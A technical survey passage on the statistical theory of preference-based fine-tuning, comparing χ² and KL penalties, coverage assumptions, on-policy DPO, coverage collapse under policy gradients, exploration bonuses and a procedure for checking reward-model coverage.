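C(π) = average of π/π₀ under π.

C(π) equals 1 + χ²(π‖π₀), where the χ² divergence is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under the reference policy, so a χ² penalty penalizes poor coverage. In the example with 1% of the probability on a very rare response, KL is 0.22 but C(π) is 100 million.

This is the right kind of penalty because the same coefficient controls the error in a policy's predicted reward. Let e be the root mean squared error of the reward estimate r̂ on the reference policy's responses. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the error in a policy's average predicted reward is at most e√C(π), and for any positive α,

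e√C(π) ≤ (α/2)·C(π) + e²/(2α).

Now let the learner maximise the average of r̂ minus (α/2)·C(π). Apart from a constant, the penalty is at least as large as the likely error for every policy at once. Applying the inequality to both the learner's choice and a target policy π* gives

loss ≤ α·C(π*) + e²/α,

which is 2e√C(π*) at the best α. The coverage of other policies does not matter. With comparisons, r̂ may also be off by a different constant for each prompt, but such constants affect all policies equally. The best α depends on C(π*), which the developer doesn't know, so they still have to tune it.

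χPO, the algorithm of Huang and colleagues, applies this idea without a separate reward model. It combines the χ² and KL penalties, which changes DPO's implicit reward from β·ln z to β·(z + ln z), where z is the density ratio. Suppose one response has a density ratio of 1 and another has an implicit reward higher by 1. At β = 0.1, the second response has a density ratio of about 22,000 in DPO and 8.8 in χPO. Huang and colleagues prove that this change to DPO is enough for a guarantee with single-policy coverage. They also show that a popular alternative, which adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss to DPO, lacks such a guarantee unless the set of policies is convex, and they don't consider that realistic for language models.

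### Fast rates under a KL penalty

Huang and colleagues measure success by reward alone. Other researchers kept the KL penalty in the measure of success, and this changes the statistics. Substituting the formula for π* into J gives

J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the objective for the estimate r̂. For each prompt, the right-hand side then equals

variance of (r̂ − r) / (2β),

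computed under some policy between π* and π̂. The loss depends on the square of the reward error. If the squared error is of order 1/n, so is the loss, and accuracy ε requires on the order of 1/ε labels instead of 1/ε². For two equally good responses that the reference policy produces equally often, an error of 0.1 in the reward difference costs only 0.00125 at β = 1. Without the penalty, a tiny error could make the learner switch completely from one response to the other.

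Which policy appears in that variance determines how much coverage a learner needs. When rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, the intermediate policy has density ratios of at most e^(1/β). Its squared error is then at most e^(1/β) times the squared error on the reference policy's responses. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, exploit this limit. Their learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood and outputs the best KL-penalised policy for that estimate, with no allowance for uncertainty. For N candidate rewards, they prove that

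(6/β)·e^(2/β + 1)·C·ln(N/δ)/ε

comparisons are enough for accuracy ε. The coefficient C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy, and it is 1 if the data come from that policy.

Wu and colleagues describe this as single-policy coverage, but the policy in their theorem is the reference policy, not the optimal one. The KL penalty extends the coverage to every policy the learner might output, but this puts an exponential factor in front of C, which is about 120 at β = 1 and about 79 billion at β = 0.1. In their simulations with six actions, greedy learning did nearly as well as optimistic learning, but they tested only β = 1, where the exponential factor is harmless.

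#### Pessimism removes the exponential factor

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that pessimism achieves the 1/ε rate under single-policy coverage, for both ordinary rewards and comparisons. It also proves that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow in proportion to the single-policy coefficient.

A short calculation shows how pessimism helps. Suppose r̂ never exceeds r, and let u = (r − r̂)/β, which is then never negative. The learned policy π̂ is proportional to π*·e^(−u). Writing E* for an average under π* and Ê for one under π̂,

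KL(π̂‖π*) = −Ê[u] − ln E*[e^(−u)] ≤ E*[u] − Ê[u] ≤ E*[u(1 − e^(−u))] ≤ E*[u²].

The first inequality is Jensen's. The second holds because Ê[u] equals E*[u·e^(−u)]/E*[e^(−u)], whose denominator is at most 1. Multiplying by β gives

loss ≤ E*[(r − r̂)²]/β.

The error now matters only on the optimal policy's responses. If r̂ could exceed r, the second inequality could fail, and the learned policy could put much of its probability on responses whose reward is overestimated.

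The same paper's analysis requires neither pessimism nor single-policy coverage when the penalty's defining function is strongly convex, as it is for the χ² divergence. The curvature of the χ² divergence stays constant as the density ratio z grows, while that of the KL divergence falls like 1/z, so the KL penalty has the least curvature where the data are sparsest.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, found the best possible rate for problems with S contexts, A actions and directly observed rewards. With C the largest density ratio of the optimal policy, accuracy ε takes on the order of

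SAC / (ε·max(ε, β))

samples, up to logarithmic factors. A pessimistic algorithm attains this rate for both strong and weak penalties, and no algorithm can beat it. The fast rate therefore applies only when ε is smaller than β. At ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the penalty saves a factor of ten compared with an unpenalised problem. At β = 0.01 or below it saves nothing.

The direction of the divergence matters too. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies the forward divergence KL(π₀‖π), which penalizes a policy for neglecting responses that the reference policy produces. The paper also obtains a 1/ε rate with pessimism and single-policy coverage, but its upper bound contains C² and its lower bound does not contain C.

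Single-policy coverage is a more substantial assumption here because the forward divergence does not put an exponential limit on the density ratio. If one rare response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the rare response about 90% of the probability, whether its reference probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

#### An example where greedy estimation fails

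Song and colleagues conjectured that single-policy coverage is not enough for the two-stage method, because a KL penalty does not induce enough pessimism. In November 2026, Liu proved a failure of this kind for observed rewards. Liu also wrote that the greedy result of Wu and colleagues has a factor exponential in the ratio of the reward range to β.

The example has one decision. The reference policy takes a common action half the time, and that action succeeds 75% of the time. It spreads the remaining probability evenly over as many rare actions as there are observations, and these succeed 50% of the time. The optimal policy nearly always takes the common action, so its density ratio is only about 2.

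In an example with 2,000 observations, a reward of 1 for success and β = 1/40, each rare action has been tried 0.5 times on average. About 17% of the rare actions have been tried and have always succeeded, usually in a single trial. Their estimated reward is 1, against 0.75 for the common action. This multiplies their weight in the greedy policy by e^(0.25·40), or about 22,000, relative to the common action, so together they receive more than 99% of the policy's probability. Liu proves that the greedy policy's expected loss is at least 9% of the value of a success, while a pessimistic learner's loss shrinks towards zero as the data grow, because an action with one trial gets a large penalty.

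Liu leaves open whether pessimism is necessary when β is large. In one of his simulations, where β was eight times the effective horizon, the estimator without a penalty did better than the pessimistic ones.

### Which assumptions reconcile the results

The results are compatible once their assumptions are stated. They all assume that the true reward or preference function belongs to the class the learner considers.

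| Result | Measure of success | Learner | Coverage assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Reward | Pessimistic, linear reward | Norm of the target's mean feature difference |
| Song and colleagues, DPO | KL-penalised reward | Unbounded implicit reward | All policies |
| Song and colleagues, two-stage | KL-penalised reward | Greedy, bounded reward model | All policies in a KL ball |
| Huang and colleagues | Reward | χ² penalty | One target policy, averaged density ratio |
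| Wu and colleagues | KL-penalised reward | Greedy, bounded reward class | Reference policy, with a factor of e^(2/β) |
| Ji and colleagues | KL-penalised reward | Pessimistic, observed rewards | Optimal policy, largest density ratio |

Greedy estimation succeeds under the assumption that rewards are bounded, and DPO can fail without it. If DPO were restricted to policies of the form π₀·e^(r/β)/Z with r between 0 and 1, it would fit the same likelihood to the same candidates as the greedy learner of Wu and colleagues, and their guarantee would apply. The counterexample to DPO needs a policy whose implicit reward is unbounded.

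A KL penalty can look sufficient in one paper and too weak in another because the papers measure success differently. Suppose a developer cares only about reward and wants to come within 0.1 of the reward of a target policy whose KL divergence from the reference is 5. The best KL-penalised policy can fall short of the target by as much as 5β, so guaranteeing this accuracy requires β ≤ 0.02. The factor e^(1/β) is then at least 5·10²¹. Greedy estimation therefore has almost no useful guarantee when the penalty is only a means of getting more reward, though it does have one when the penalty is part of the developer's objective.

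The lower bounds do not contradict the greedy result either. The number of samples must grow with the optimal policy's density ratio, but with reference data and bounded rewards that ratio is at most e^(1/β), a factor the greedy bound already includes. The greedy bound is not useful for Liu's example because the factor e^(2/β) is e⁸⁰ and ln N grows with the number of observations, since the number of rare actions does.

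The same distinction explains why two results on general preferences only seem to conflict. Such preferences need not come from any reward and may be circular, so a natural goal is a policy that does well against every opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for this, because the data must also be informative about the opponents. Wu and colleagues obtain a guarantee for greedy learning because their KL penalty keeps both the learned policy and its opponents near the reference policy. Their bound contains e^(8/β), which is about 5·10³⁴ at β = 0.1.

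### Ratings or differences between ratings

Some data sets contain numerical scores for several responses to each prompt. A developer can then fit the scores directly or fit only the differences between responses to the same prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare the two methods when the expected score is

f(x, a) + b(x),

where the learner's class contains f but b can be any function of the prompt. For instance, customers with a difficult problem may give low scores whatever the assistant writes.

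Ignoring b can reverse the sign of an estimate. Suppose a warning raises the score by 0.5, hard prompts lower all scores by 2, and half of the prompts are hard. Suppose also that 80% of responses to hard prompts contain a warning, but only 20% of responses to easy prompts do. Regressing the scores on the warning, with an intercept, then gives an estimated effect of −0.7, because responses with warnings are more often responses to hard prompts. Taking differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt cancels b and gives the correct 0.5.

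Differencing also removes the variation between prompts. In the example, the variance of the warning feature is 0.25 overall and 0.16 within prompts, so little is lost. If 99% of the responses to hard prompts and 1% of those to easy ones had the warning, the variance within prompts would be only 0.0099. Estimating the effect from differences would then take at least 25 times as many scores. If b were zero, those extra scores would be unnecessary.

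The theorems of Lee and colleagues show the same trade-off. When the learner chooses from a finite class of functions, differencing removes the error from b, and one of the remaining terms shrinks with the total number of scores instead of the number of prompts. For linear rewards, neither method is always better. The bound for direct fitting contains terms for the bias from b, while the bound for differencing contains a term that grows when the centred features are poorly conditioned. That term falls with the square of the number of scores, so it matters mostly in small data sets.

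A developer can check the conditioning before fitting anything by comparing the eigenvalues of the ordinary and centred feature covariances. Detecting the prompt-level bias b requires the scores. If fitting the scores directly and fitting their differences give clearly different weights to a feature that varies substantially within prompts, this bias is a likely cause, and the estimate from differences is safer.

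## Collecting new preferences from the model being trained

A developer who can keep paying for labels is not limited to the coverage of the first data set. In on-policy preference learning, the model generates pairs of responses, people or a reward model label them, and training updates the model before it generates the next batch. Each update changes the sampling policy, and therefore the feature directions that the next labels cover. Depending on the training method, coverage can improve quickly from batch to batch or get much worse.

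### How one batch improves the next

Kim and colleagues analyse the simplest version, on-policy DPO. In every round, the current model draws two independent responses to each of n prompts, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch. The reference policy π₀ in the DPO loss stays the same throughout.

The policies again have the form π₀·e^(θ'φ), with θ of length at most R. The target π* maximises reward minus a KL penalty of weight β, so its parameter θ* is the reward's parameter divided by β. Let r be the distance between the current policy's parameter and θ*, and let C(r) be the largest centred coefficient C(π→π*) among policies whose parameters are within r of θ*. Since C(r) is at most the density-ratio bound e²ʳ, policies near the target cover it well. Training can therefore improve the data it collects by moving the policy closer to the target.

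For one round, let π be the policy that generated the batch, w the error in θ after fitting, and S(·) the centred feature covariance.

1. With bounded rewards, DPO makes w'S(π)w at most of order dR²/n.
2. By the definition of C(r), w'S(π*)w ≤ C(r)·w'S(π)w.
3. If the smallest eigenvalue of S(π*) is at least λ, then λ‖w‖² ≤ w'S(π*)w.

Together, these give

(new distance)² ≤ order of (dR²/(λn))·C(r).

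If n is large enough, the new distance is smaller than the old one. The next batch then comes from a policy with a smaller coverage coefficient, so the same number of labels gives a smaller error.

For illustration, drop the constants and the factor d/λ, let R = 5 and n = 2,500, and suppose that C(r) = 1,000^(r/5), so that coverage starts at 1,000:

| Round | Coverage coefficient of the sampling policy | Error bound after the round |
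|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 79 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

If all 10,000 labels came from the first policy, the same formula would give an error of 1.58.

Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every method that learns only from the initial policy's responses. Their worst case has one prompt, a separate feature for each response, and a target that spreads its probability almost evenly. The initial policy gives nearly all its probability to a few responses, so most pairs contain little information about the rest, however many pairs the developer collects. Writing C for C(R), the two sample sizes for an error of ε in θ are

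offline: at least C/ε²; on-policy: at most max(R²/ε², C·ln(R/ε)).

With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the offline learner needs 100,000 labels and the on-policy learner about 3,900. Poor initial coverage multiplies the number of labels the offline learner needs to reach a given accuracy, whereas the on-policy learner needs extra labels only once, at the start.

The figure of 3,900 is a little low because the formula omits a logarithm from its first term. About four equal batches of 2,500 would total roughly 10,000 labels. Kim and colleagues show that unequal batches can avoid this increase if C(r) grows faster than r². The first batch has to be large because coverage is poor, the next ones can be smaller, and a large final batch provides the precision.

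#### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, accurate labels and a target within the policy class. It also requires the square root of C(r) to be convex in r, a mild condition because one can substitute an upper bound such as e²ʳ.

The lower bound λ on the target's covariance is more restrictive, because it requires the target policy to vary in every feature direction. If the ideal assistant includes a warning in 99.9% of its responses to every prompt, the variance of the warning feature is only 0.001, so λ can be at most 0.001. Even with ten features and λ at its upper limit of 1/d, or 0.1, the factors omitted from the comparison above come to about 280,000, excluding logarithmic factors. Mixing in responses from a preferential G-optimal design removes the need for this lower bound.

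#### Experiments

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, using labels from a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length, the initial model won 32.0% of comparisons. Three rounds of on-policy DPO raised this to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%, while three epochs of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%.

In a summarisation test, off-policy DPO was trained for five epochs on the first on-policy batch. It levelled off early and then got worse, while on-policy DPO improved quickly and finished well ahead. The results agree with the theory, but the on-policy run also had five times as many labelled pairs, so better coverage is not the only possible explanation.

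### Coverage collapse

Many developers train with policy gradients instead of DPO. REINFORCE, which PPO and GRPO build on, adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that most increases expected reward under the current policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that coverage can deteriorate exponentially during such training while expected reward keeps rising.

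Their coverage coefficient is one over the probability of an optimal response, averaged over prompts. For one prompt, this is the expected number of samples needed to see an optimal response. The example has a single prompt and a target accuracy ε of at most 1/64:

| Response | Reward | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε others | 0 | 1/2 in total |

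The initial coefficient is 6, so drawing a few dozen responses and keeping the best would almost certainly find Response 1. Shared features cannot cause the failure because each response has its own logit, a score whose exponential is proportional to the response's probability. Sampling noise is also ruled out because the learner uses exact gradients.

Without a KL penalty, a gradient step changes each logit by

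step size × probability × (reward − average reward).

The average reward starts near ½, so for small ε the logit of Response 1 rises by about 1/12 of the step size and that of Response 2 by about 1/6. Response 2's logit rises faster because the model produces that response twice as often, even though its reward is slightly lower. The logits of the bad responses hardly fall, because each has a tiny probability. These responses lose probability mainly because the logit of Response 2 rises, which also takes probability away from Response 1. Expected reward rises throughout, since most of the probability that moves comes from responses with zero reward.

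Eventually Response 2 has almost all the probability. The logit of Response 1 then grows at a rate proportional to its own tiny probability times 3ε, so recovery is very slow. Huang and colleagues prove that before the policy can stay within ε of the optimum, its coverage coefficient must exceed

e^(1/(4√ε))/7.

This is about 390 at ε = 0.001 and ten billion at ε = 0.0001, but at ε = 0.01 it is below the initial value of 6.

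A KL penalty towards the initial model does not prevent the collapse. If its weight is above 3ε/ln 4, or about 2.2ε, even the best penalised policy uses Response 2 too often to come within ε of the optimum. A weaker penalty has a strong effect only after coverage has collapsed.

The theorem concerns a small final gain in accuracy, because a developer who stops training in the collapsed state loses only about 3ε. Huang and colleagues also simulated a version with a larger gap, in which the second response has a reward of 0.8 and the best one starts with probability 1/16. REINFORCE with a fixed reference went through a long plateau and took 7,364 gradient steps to reach an expected reward of 0.99.

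### Resetting the reference

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to use a strong KL penalty and repeatedly replace its reference with the current policy. They call this Approximate Policy Mirror Descent. If the learner solves each penalised problem exactly, the policy after t resets is proportional to

π₀·e^(t·r/β),

where r is now the reward. Every reset multiplies a response's weight by e^(r/β), so the best responses gain on all the others each time and coverage never gets worse. The loss after t resets is at most β·ln(C)/t, where C is the initial coverage coefficient. With C = 6 and β = 1, a loss of 0.01 takes at most 180 resets.

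Real learners solve each problem only approximately, and the errors accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that the policy still converges at nearly this rate if, in each of T rounds, its KL divergence from the exact solution is at most

1/(64·C·T²·ln(eT)).

For most prompts, every policy during training then produces optimal responses at least half as often as the initial model does. The tolerance is strict, about 6·10⁻⁹ for C = 6, β = 1 and a loss of 0.01. The paper shows that, for linear rewards and policies, simplified versions of PPO, GRPO and the method behind the Kimi models can meet such requirements in a polynomial number of steps. For the PPO version, the number is of order C/ε³, up to logarithmic factors and the scale of the rewards.

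At ε = 0.0001, 1/ε³ is a trillion, while the lower bound for REINFORCE with a fixed reference is about 57 billion steps at the largest step size the theorem allows. The proofs therefore establish a difference between the two methods only at smaller ε. The simulation shows a benefit at much coarser accuracy. The policy reached a reward of 0.99 after 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps, and after 520 steps with a reset every ten.

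### Why improvement and collapse are compatible

The two theories describe different kinds of training. In each round, Kim and colleagues' DPO learner fully solves a convex problem before sampling again. The intermediate policies do not matter, because the data for that round are already collected. REINFORCE follows the gradient of a non-concave objective, and the size of each step depends on how often the current policy produces good responses.

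The two papers also have different goals. Kim and colleagues want the best policy for a given KL penalty, and their batch size grows with 1/λ. Huang and colleagues want the highest reward, which requires a penalty of almost zero. In the collapse example with ε = 0.01 and the strongest penalty allowed, the target policy gives each bad response a probability of about 2·10⁻²². Comparisons between those responses make λ no larger than that, so the guarantee for on-policy DPO would require more than 10²¹ labels. The collapse example therefore does not contradict the coverage-improvement theorem, which gives no useful guarantee in that case.

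Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove a lemma that connects the two cases. If a policy falls short of the optimal KL-penalised objective by g, rewards lie between 0 and M, and density ratios with the reference stay between e^(−M/β) and e^(M/β), then the optimal policy's density ratio relative to that policy, averaged over the optimal policy's responses, is at most

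1 + κ·g/β,

where κ grows like e^(2M/β). With M = 1 and g = 0.01, the bound is 1.09 at β = 1 and about 49 million at β = 0.1. A nearly optimal policy must therefore cover the target well under a strong penalty, but not under a weak one. Without a penalty, two deterministic policies can earn almost the same reward and never produce the same response.

Researchers still disagree about whether online DPO is prone to the same collapse. Huang, Jiang and colleagues write that it is when the reference is fixed, because a squared-loss version of it has the same solution as the KL-penalised objective. But their theorem covers only REINFORCE, and two methods can take different paths to the same solution. Under the assumptions of Kim and colleagues, on-policy DPO avoids the collapse with large batches and complete fits. Neither theorem establishes whether it does so with small batches or only a few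 gradient steps per batch.

The two groups also give opposite advice about resets. Kim and colleagues warn against them because the policy π₀·e^(t·r/β) eventually produces only the highest-reward response. In their experiments, they tested REBEL, a method that fits reward differences and resets its reference every round. Its AlpacaEval win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracts the reward the model has already learned kept improving, reaching 44.1%. The differences are small, but the warning makes sense for a developer who wants the KL-penalised policy itself.

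Such a developer can still use resets if they stop in time. By the formula above, t exact rounds at weight β give the same policy as a single optimisation at weight β/t. Ten rounds at weight 1 therefore produce the target policy for weight 0.1, and each round is an easier optimisation problem.

### Adding an exploration bonus

On-policy sampling is passive, since the learner gets information only about responses the model produces. Optimistic methods, as in linear bandits, favour responses whose reward could still be high. Xiong and colleagues explore with a separate policy, while XPO, by Xie and colleagues (2024), adds an optimism term to the DPO objective.

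With rewards between 0 and M, the total loss of XPO over T rounds is of order

M·e^(2M)·√(K·T),

where K measures how well a single data distribution can cover all the policies in the class. The exponential factor, already about 22,000 at M = 5, comes from the flatness of the logistic curve at large reward gaps.

Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid the exponential factor for their algorithm POPO by measuring its regret in win probability instead of reward. If a response's reward exceeds its opponent's by 6 instead of 5, its win probability rises only from 99.3% to 99.8%. A reward error that hardly changes the labels therefore adds little to this regret. But low regret against a weak opponent doesn't show that a policy is good, so the policy that supplies the opponents has to improve as well.

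Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, bring the covariance-weighted norm into the bonus. Their method, DEPO, represents each response by the average of a frozen model's hidden states, projected to 512 dimensions. With V as the regularised design matrix of past feature differences, the uncertainty for a pair with difference z is

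b = c·√(z'V⁻¹z).

The practical objective adds a term σ(β·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + b) for each past response y, where σ is the logistic function and b is the uncertainty bonus. This term always rewards raising the probability of y, and the reward is stronger where σ is steeper. If β·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) is −2, because the model now gives y much less probability than π₀ does, a bonus of 1 raises the slope from 0.105 to 0.197. The bonus helps the model return to responses it may have dropped based on little evidence.

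DEPO's bound still contains a factor exponential in the length of the reward parameter, so it does not share POPO's advantage. Zhang and colleagues also argue that diverse feature differences reduce the exploration term in the bound from order d√T to √(dT/γ), where diversity means that the average outer product of the feature differences has smallest eigenvalue at least γ. But they assume feature differences of length at most one, which makes γ at most 1/d and √(dT/γ) at least d√T. Diversity therefore does not improve this bound, up to logarithmic factors.

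The experiments are more favourable. Starting from a Llama-3-8B model with an AlpacaEval win rate of 10.2%, three rounds of each method gave these results:

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate on prompts like those in training |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, no bonus | 36.1% | 72.5% |
| XPO | 38.2% | 72.9% |
| POPO | 40.1% | 73.2% |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 74.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from online training itself, and the best bonus adds 5.4 and 1.6 percentage points. On medium-difficulty programming problems, where test cases determined the preferences, the initial model solved 3.8%, online DPO 14.5%, and DEPO 18.8%.

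Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to better coverage, but their figures do not establish this. For online DPO, they report that ten eigenvalues account for 69% of the total and that the effective dimension is 73% of the full dimension. These figures are inconsistent, because by their own definition the first limits the effective dimension to 21, about 4% of the full 512.

### What exploration cannot avoid

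A bonus can only favour responses that the model has generated. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) derived a lower bound on computation from this limitation. In the worst case, the number of samples required by any method that learns by sampling from the base model grows with the base model's coverage coefficient for the target. If a good response has a probability of one in a million, a million samples have only a 63% chance of including it.

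Foster and colleagues count samples from the model separately from reward queries, which matters because the two cost very different amounts. Optimism, active selection or optimal design can reduce the number of labels needed, but in the worst case they don't reduce the number of responses the learner has to generate.

The bound depends on how the learner is allowed to use the model. Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, compares learners that must always start generating from the prompt with learners that can return to an unfinished response and continue from there. In the paper's example, only one sequence of H tokens is correct. The model slightly favours the correct next token until it makes a mistake, after which it chooses tokens uniformly at random.

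Suppose there are two possible tokens, the correct one has probability 0.6, and H = 50. A learner that starts from the prompt needs at least 25 billion samples to reliably distinguish two models that differ only in the last correct token. Seeing the full token probabilities along each sampled response does not help, because the learner still has to reach the last step. A learner that can return to a partial response identifies one token at a time, so 17,300 samples are enough to recover the whole sequence with 95% probability. Rege proves that this difference in access can also create an exponential gap in KL-penalised training with the same reward and policy class.

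*Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (Guo, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a practical version on school mathematics problems with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 64 increased accuracy from 64.1% to 66.2%, with most of the gain by 16 attempts. Restarting from late points in failed attempts raised accuracy to 67.7%, modestly better than 64 full attempts.

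### Tests on language models

One way to look for lost coverage is to measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises this to 90% on one problem but lowers it to 0.1% on the other. Average accuracy rises from 10% to 45%, but average pass@100 falls from almost 100% to 55%. The coverage coefficient from the collapse theorem, which is the average of 1/(success probability), rises from 10 to about 500.

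Yue and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in reasoning models. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better at small k, but the base models caught up as k grew. This suggests that training mostly made existing solutions more frequent.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, directly varied the initial probability of the rewarded output. They rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. Before this, they trained some models on the quotation and left others unmodified.

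| Model | Unmodified: before and after RL | Trained on the quotation: before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

When Clay and colleagues first trained the models to avoid the quotation, all four started at 0.00% and stayed there. The largest model failed and a slightly smaller one succeeded, so initial probability mattered more here than size. If a model scores 0.00% in 10,000 samples, its probability of producing the quotation is probably below 0.03%, though not necessarily zero. That is too low for a short training run to find the quotation by chance.

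However, the initial probability needed for success varies by task. Clay and colleagues repeated the test with one math competition problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved 3.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct answer raised this to 10.2%, although almost the same initial probability had been enough for near-perfect success with the quotation.

Partial credit raised the success rate on both tasks. On the competition problem, it rose to 92.2% when a second model also rewarded correct intermediate steps. On the quotation, rewarding similar text raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from 0.48% to nearly 50%. Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach new behaviour if the reward is detailed and accurate enough, and that the limits Yue and colleagues found come from sparse rewards.

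Their data support the narrower conclusion that the detailed reward made a rare solution common, which is compatible with the finding of Yue and colleagues. The initial model had a 3.9% chance of solving the competition problem on each attempt, so it already had a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. In the version trained to avoid the correct answer, partial credit raised the average reward to about 0.6, but the model still never gave the correct answer.

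Accuracy on a single attempt can rise even when the reward contains no useful information. Clay and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and its accuracy rose. Frequent responses receive more random rewards, so training can make an already likely answer more likely. The same training cut the accuracy of an OLMo 3 model on school mathematics from 86% to about 32%.

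Yuan and colleagues (2025), however, report that language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones. A model can have good coverage of each component skill but almost none of the combination, so whether training counts as new learning depends partly on whether one measures coverage for whole responses or for the steps within them.

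## Checking the assumptions on a real reward model

A developer with a trained reward model, its preference data and some responses from the optimised policy can check coverage directly. The calculation uses only the model's last layer, so it takes little compute compared with training. It finds directions in feature space where the labels provide too little information to score the policy's current responses reliably. It cannot establish that the features or the linear model are right, because that requires new labels.

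### A checking procedure

1. Fix the features. Use the reward model's last hidden layer as φ and keep it frozen during the check.
2. For each labelled pair, compute the difference z between the two feature vectors and the model's probability p that the first response wins. Add up p(1 − p)zz' over all pairs to get a matrix H.
3. Inspect the eigenvalues of H. Along a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue h, the standard error of the predicted reward is about 1/√h.
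4. For a sample of prompts, draw one response from the optimised policy and one from the reference policy. Let u be the difference between their features and compute √(u'H⁻¹u), the standard error of the predicted improvement. Do the same for held-out pairs that resemble the training data.
5. Ask people to compare pairs for which this norm is large, starting with those where the reward model also predicts a large improvement.
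6. Add the labels, refit the head and return to step 4 as the policy moves. If training has changed the hidden layer, return to step 1 and recompute the features of the old pairs too.

H is the Fisher information for the weights of the linear head. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses the same matrix to decide which comparisons to label. It tested eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two rules from classical experimental design, applied to the last layer, gave strong and stable results. Also allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made labelling more efficient. Such comparisons can provide information about features that hardly vary between responses to the same prompt, but they also reintroduce any prompt-level bias in people's judgements.

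Taking differences between responses to the same prompt already centres the features, and subtracting the mean difference as well can remove useful information. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, after centring these differences at zero. If every preferred response lists the steps, no rejected one does, and the pairs differ in nothing else, subtracting the average difference leaves a matrix of zeros, even though every label concerned the steps. H does not have this problem because z and −z have the same outer product.

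### An invented spectrum

All the numbers in this example are invented. A reward model has six features and 10,000 labelled comparisons. The last two columns show the components of the feature difference for an ordinary held-out pair and for an optimised response paired with a reference response.

| Direction | Eigenvalue of H | Standard error at unit length | Ordinary pair | Optimised pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
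| 1 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Both differences have length 0.76, but the standard error is 0.04 for the ordinary pair and 0.59 for the optimised one. Directions 5 and 6 account for 99% of the optimised pair's variance. Direction 6 contributes the most, even though the optimised response moves only 0.05 along it.

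A predicted improvement of 0.8 is 19 standard errors for the ordinary pair and 1.4 for the optimised one. Two standard errors would be a reasonable allowance for a pair chosen before labelling. However, the policy found its response by optimising the fitted reward, so the direction depends on noise in the labels, and the allowance should come from the confidence ellipsoid. At 95% confidence, that allowance is 3.5 standard errors for six features and about 65 for 4,096. With a real model, the norm is therefore more useful for ranking responses than for computing exact intervals.

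Another 10,000 comparisons of the old kind would reduce the optimised pair's standard error from 0.59 to 0.41, while just 50 labels on pairs like this one would reduce it to 0.27.

New labels also help distinguish missing data from a wrong model. If the predicted improvement is 0.8, the optimised response should win 69% of comparisons. Suppose it wins only 45 out of 100, which implies a reward difference of −0.2. The gap between this and the prediction is about 1.6 standard errors, including the noise in the new labels, so poor coverage could explain it. For the ordinary pair, the same result would be almost five standard errors from the prediction, and the developer should suspect the features or the linear model.

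### Measurements on language models

Papers on reward models rarely report these eigenvalues, but some results indicate how concentrated they are. Luo and colleagues analysed 550,000 comparisons with two reward models, one built on Gemma-2B (2,048 features) and one on Llama 3 8B (4,096 features). They used each leading eigenvector on its own as a reward. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the top eigenvector scored 73.5% with Gemma-2B and 86.9% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 73.3% and 86.2% for heads trained on the same data. When they combined eigenvectors to fit particular preferences, the gains levelled off after about 100 eigenvectors.

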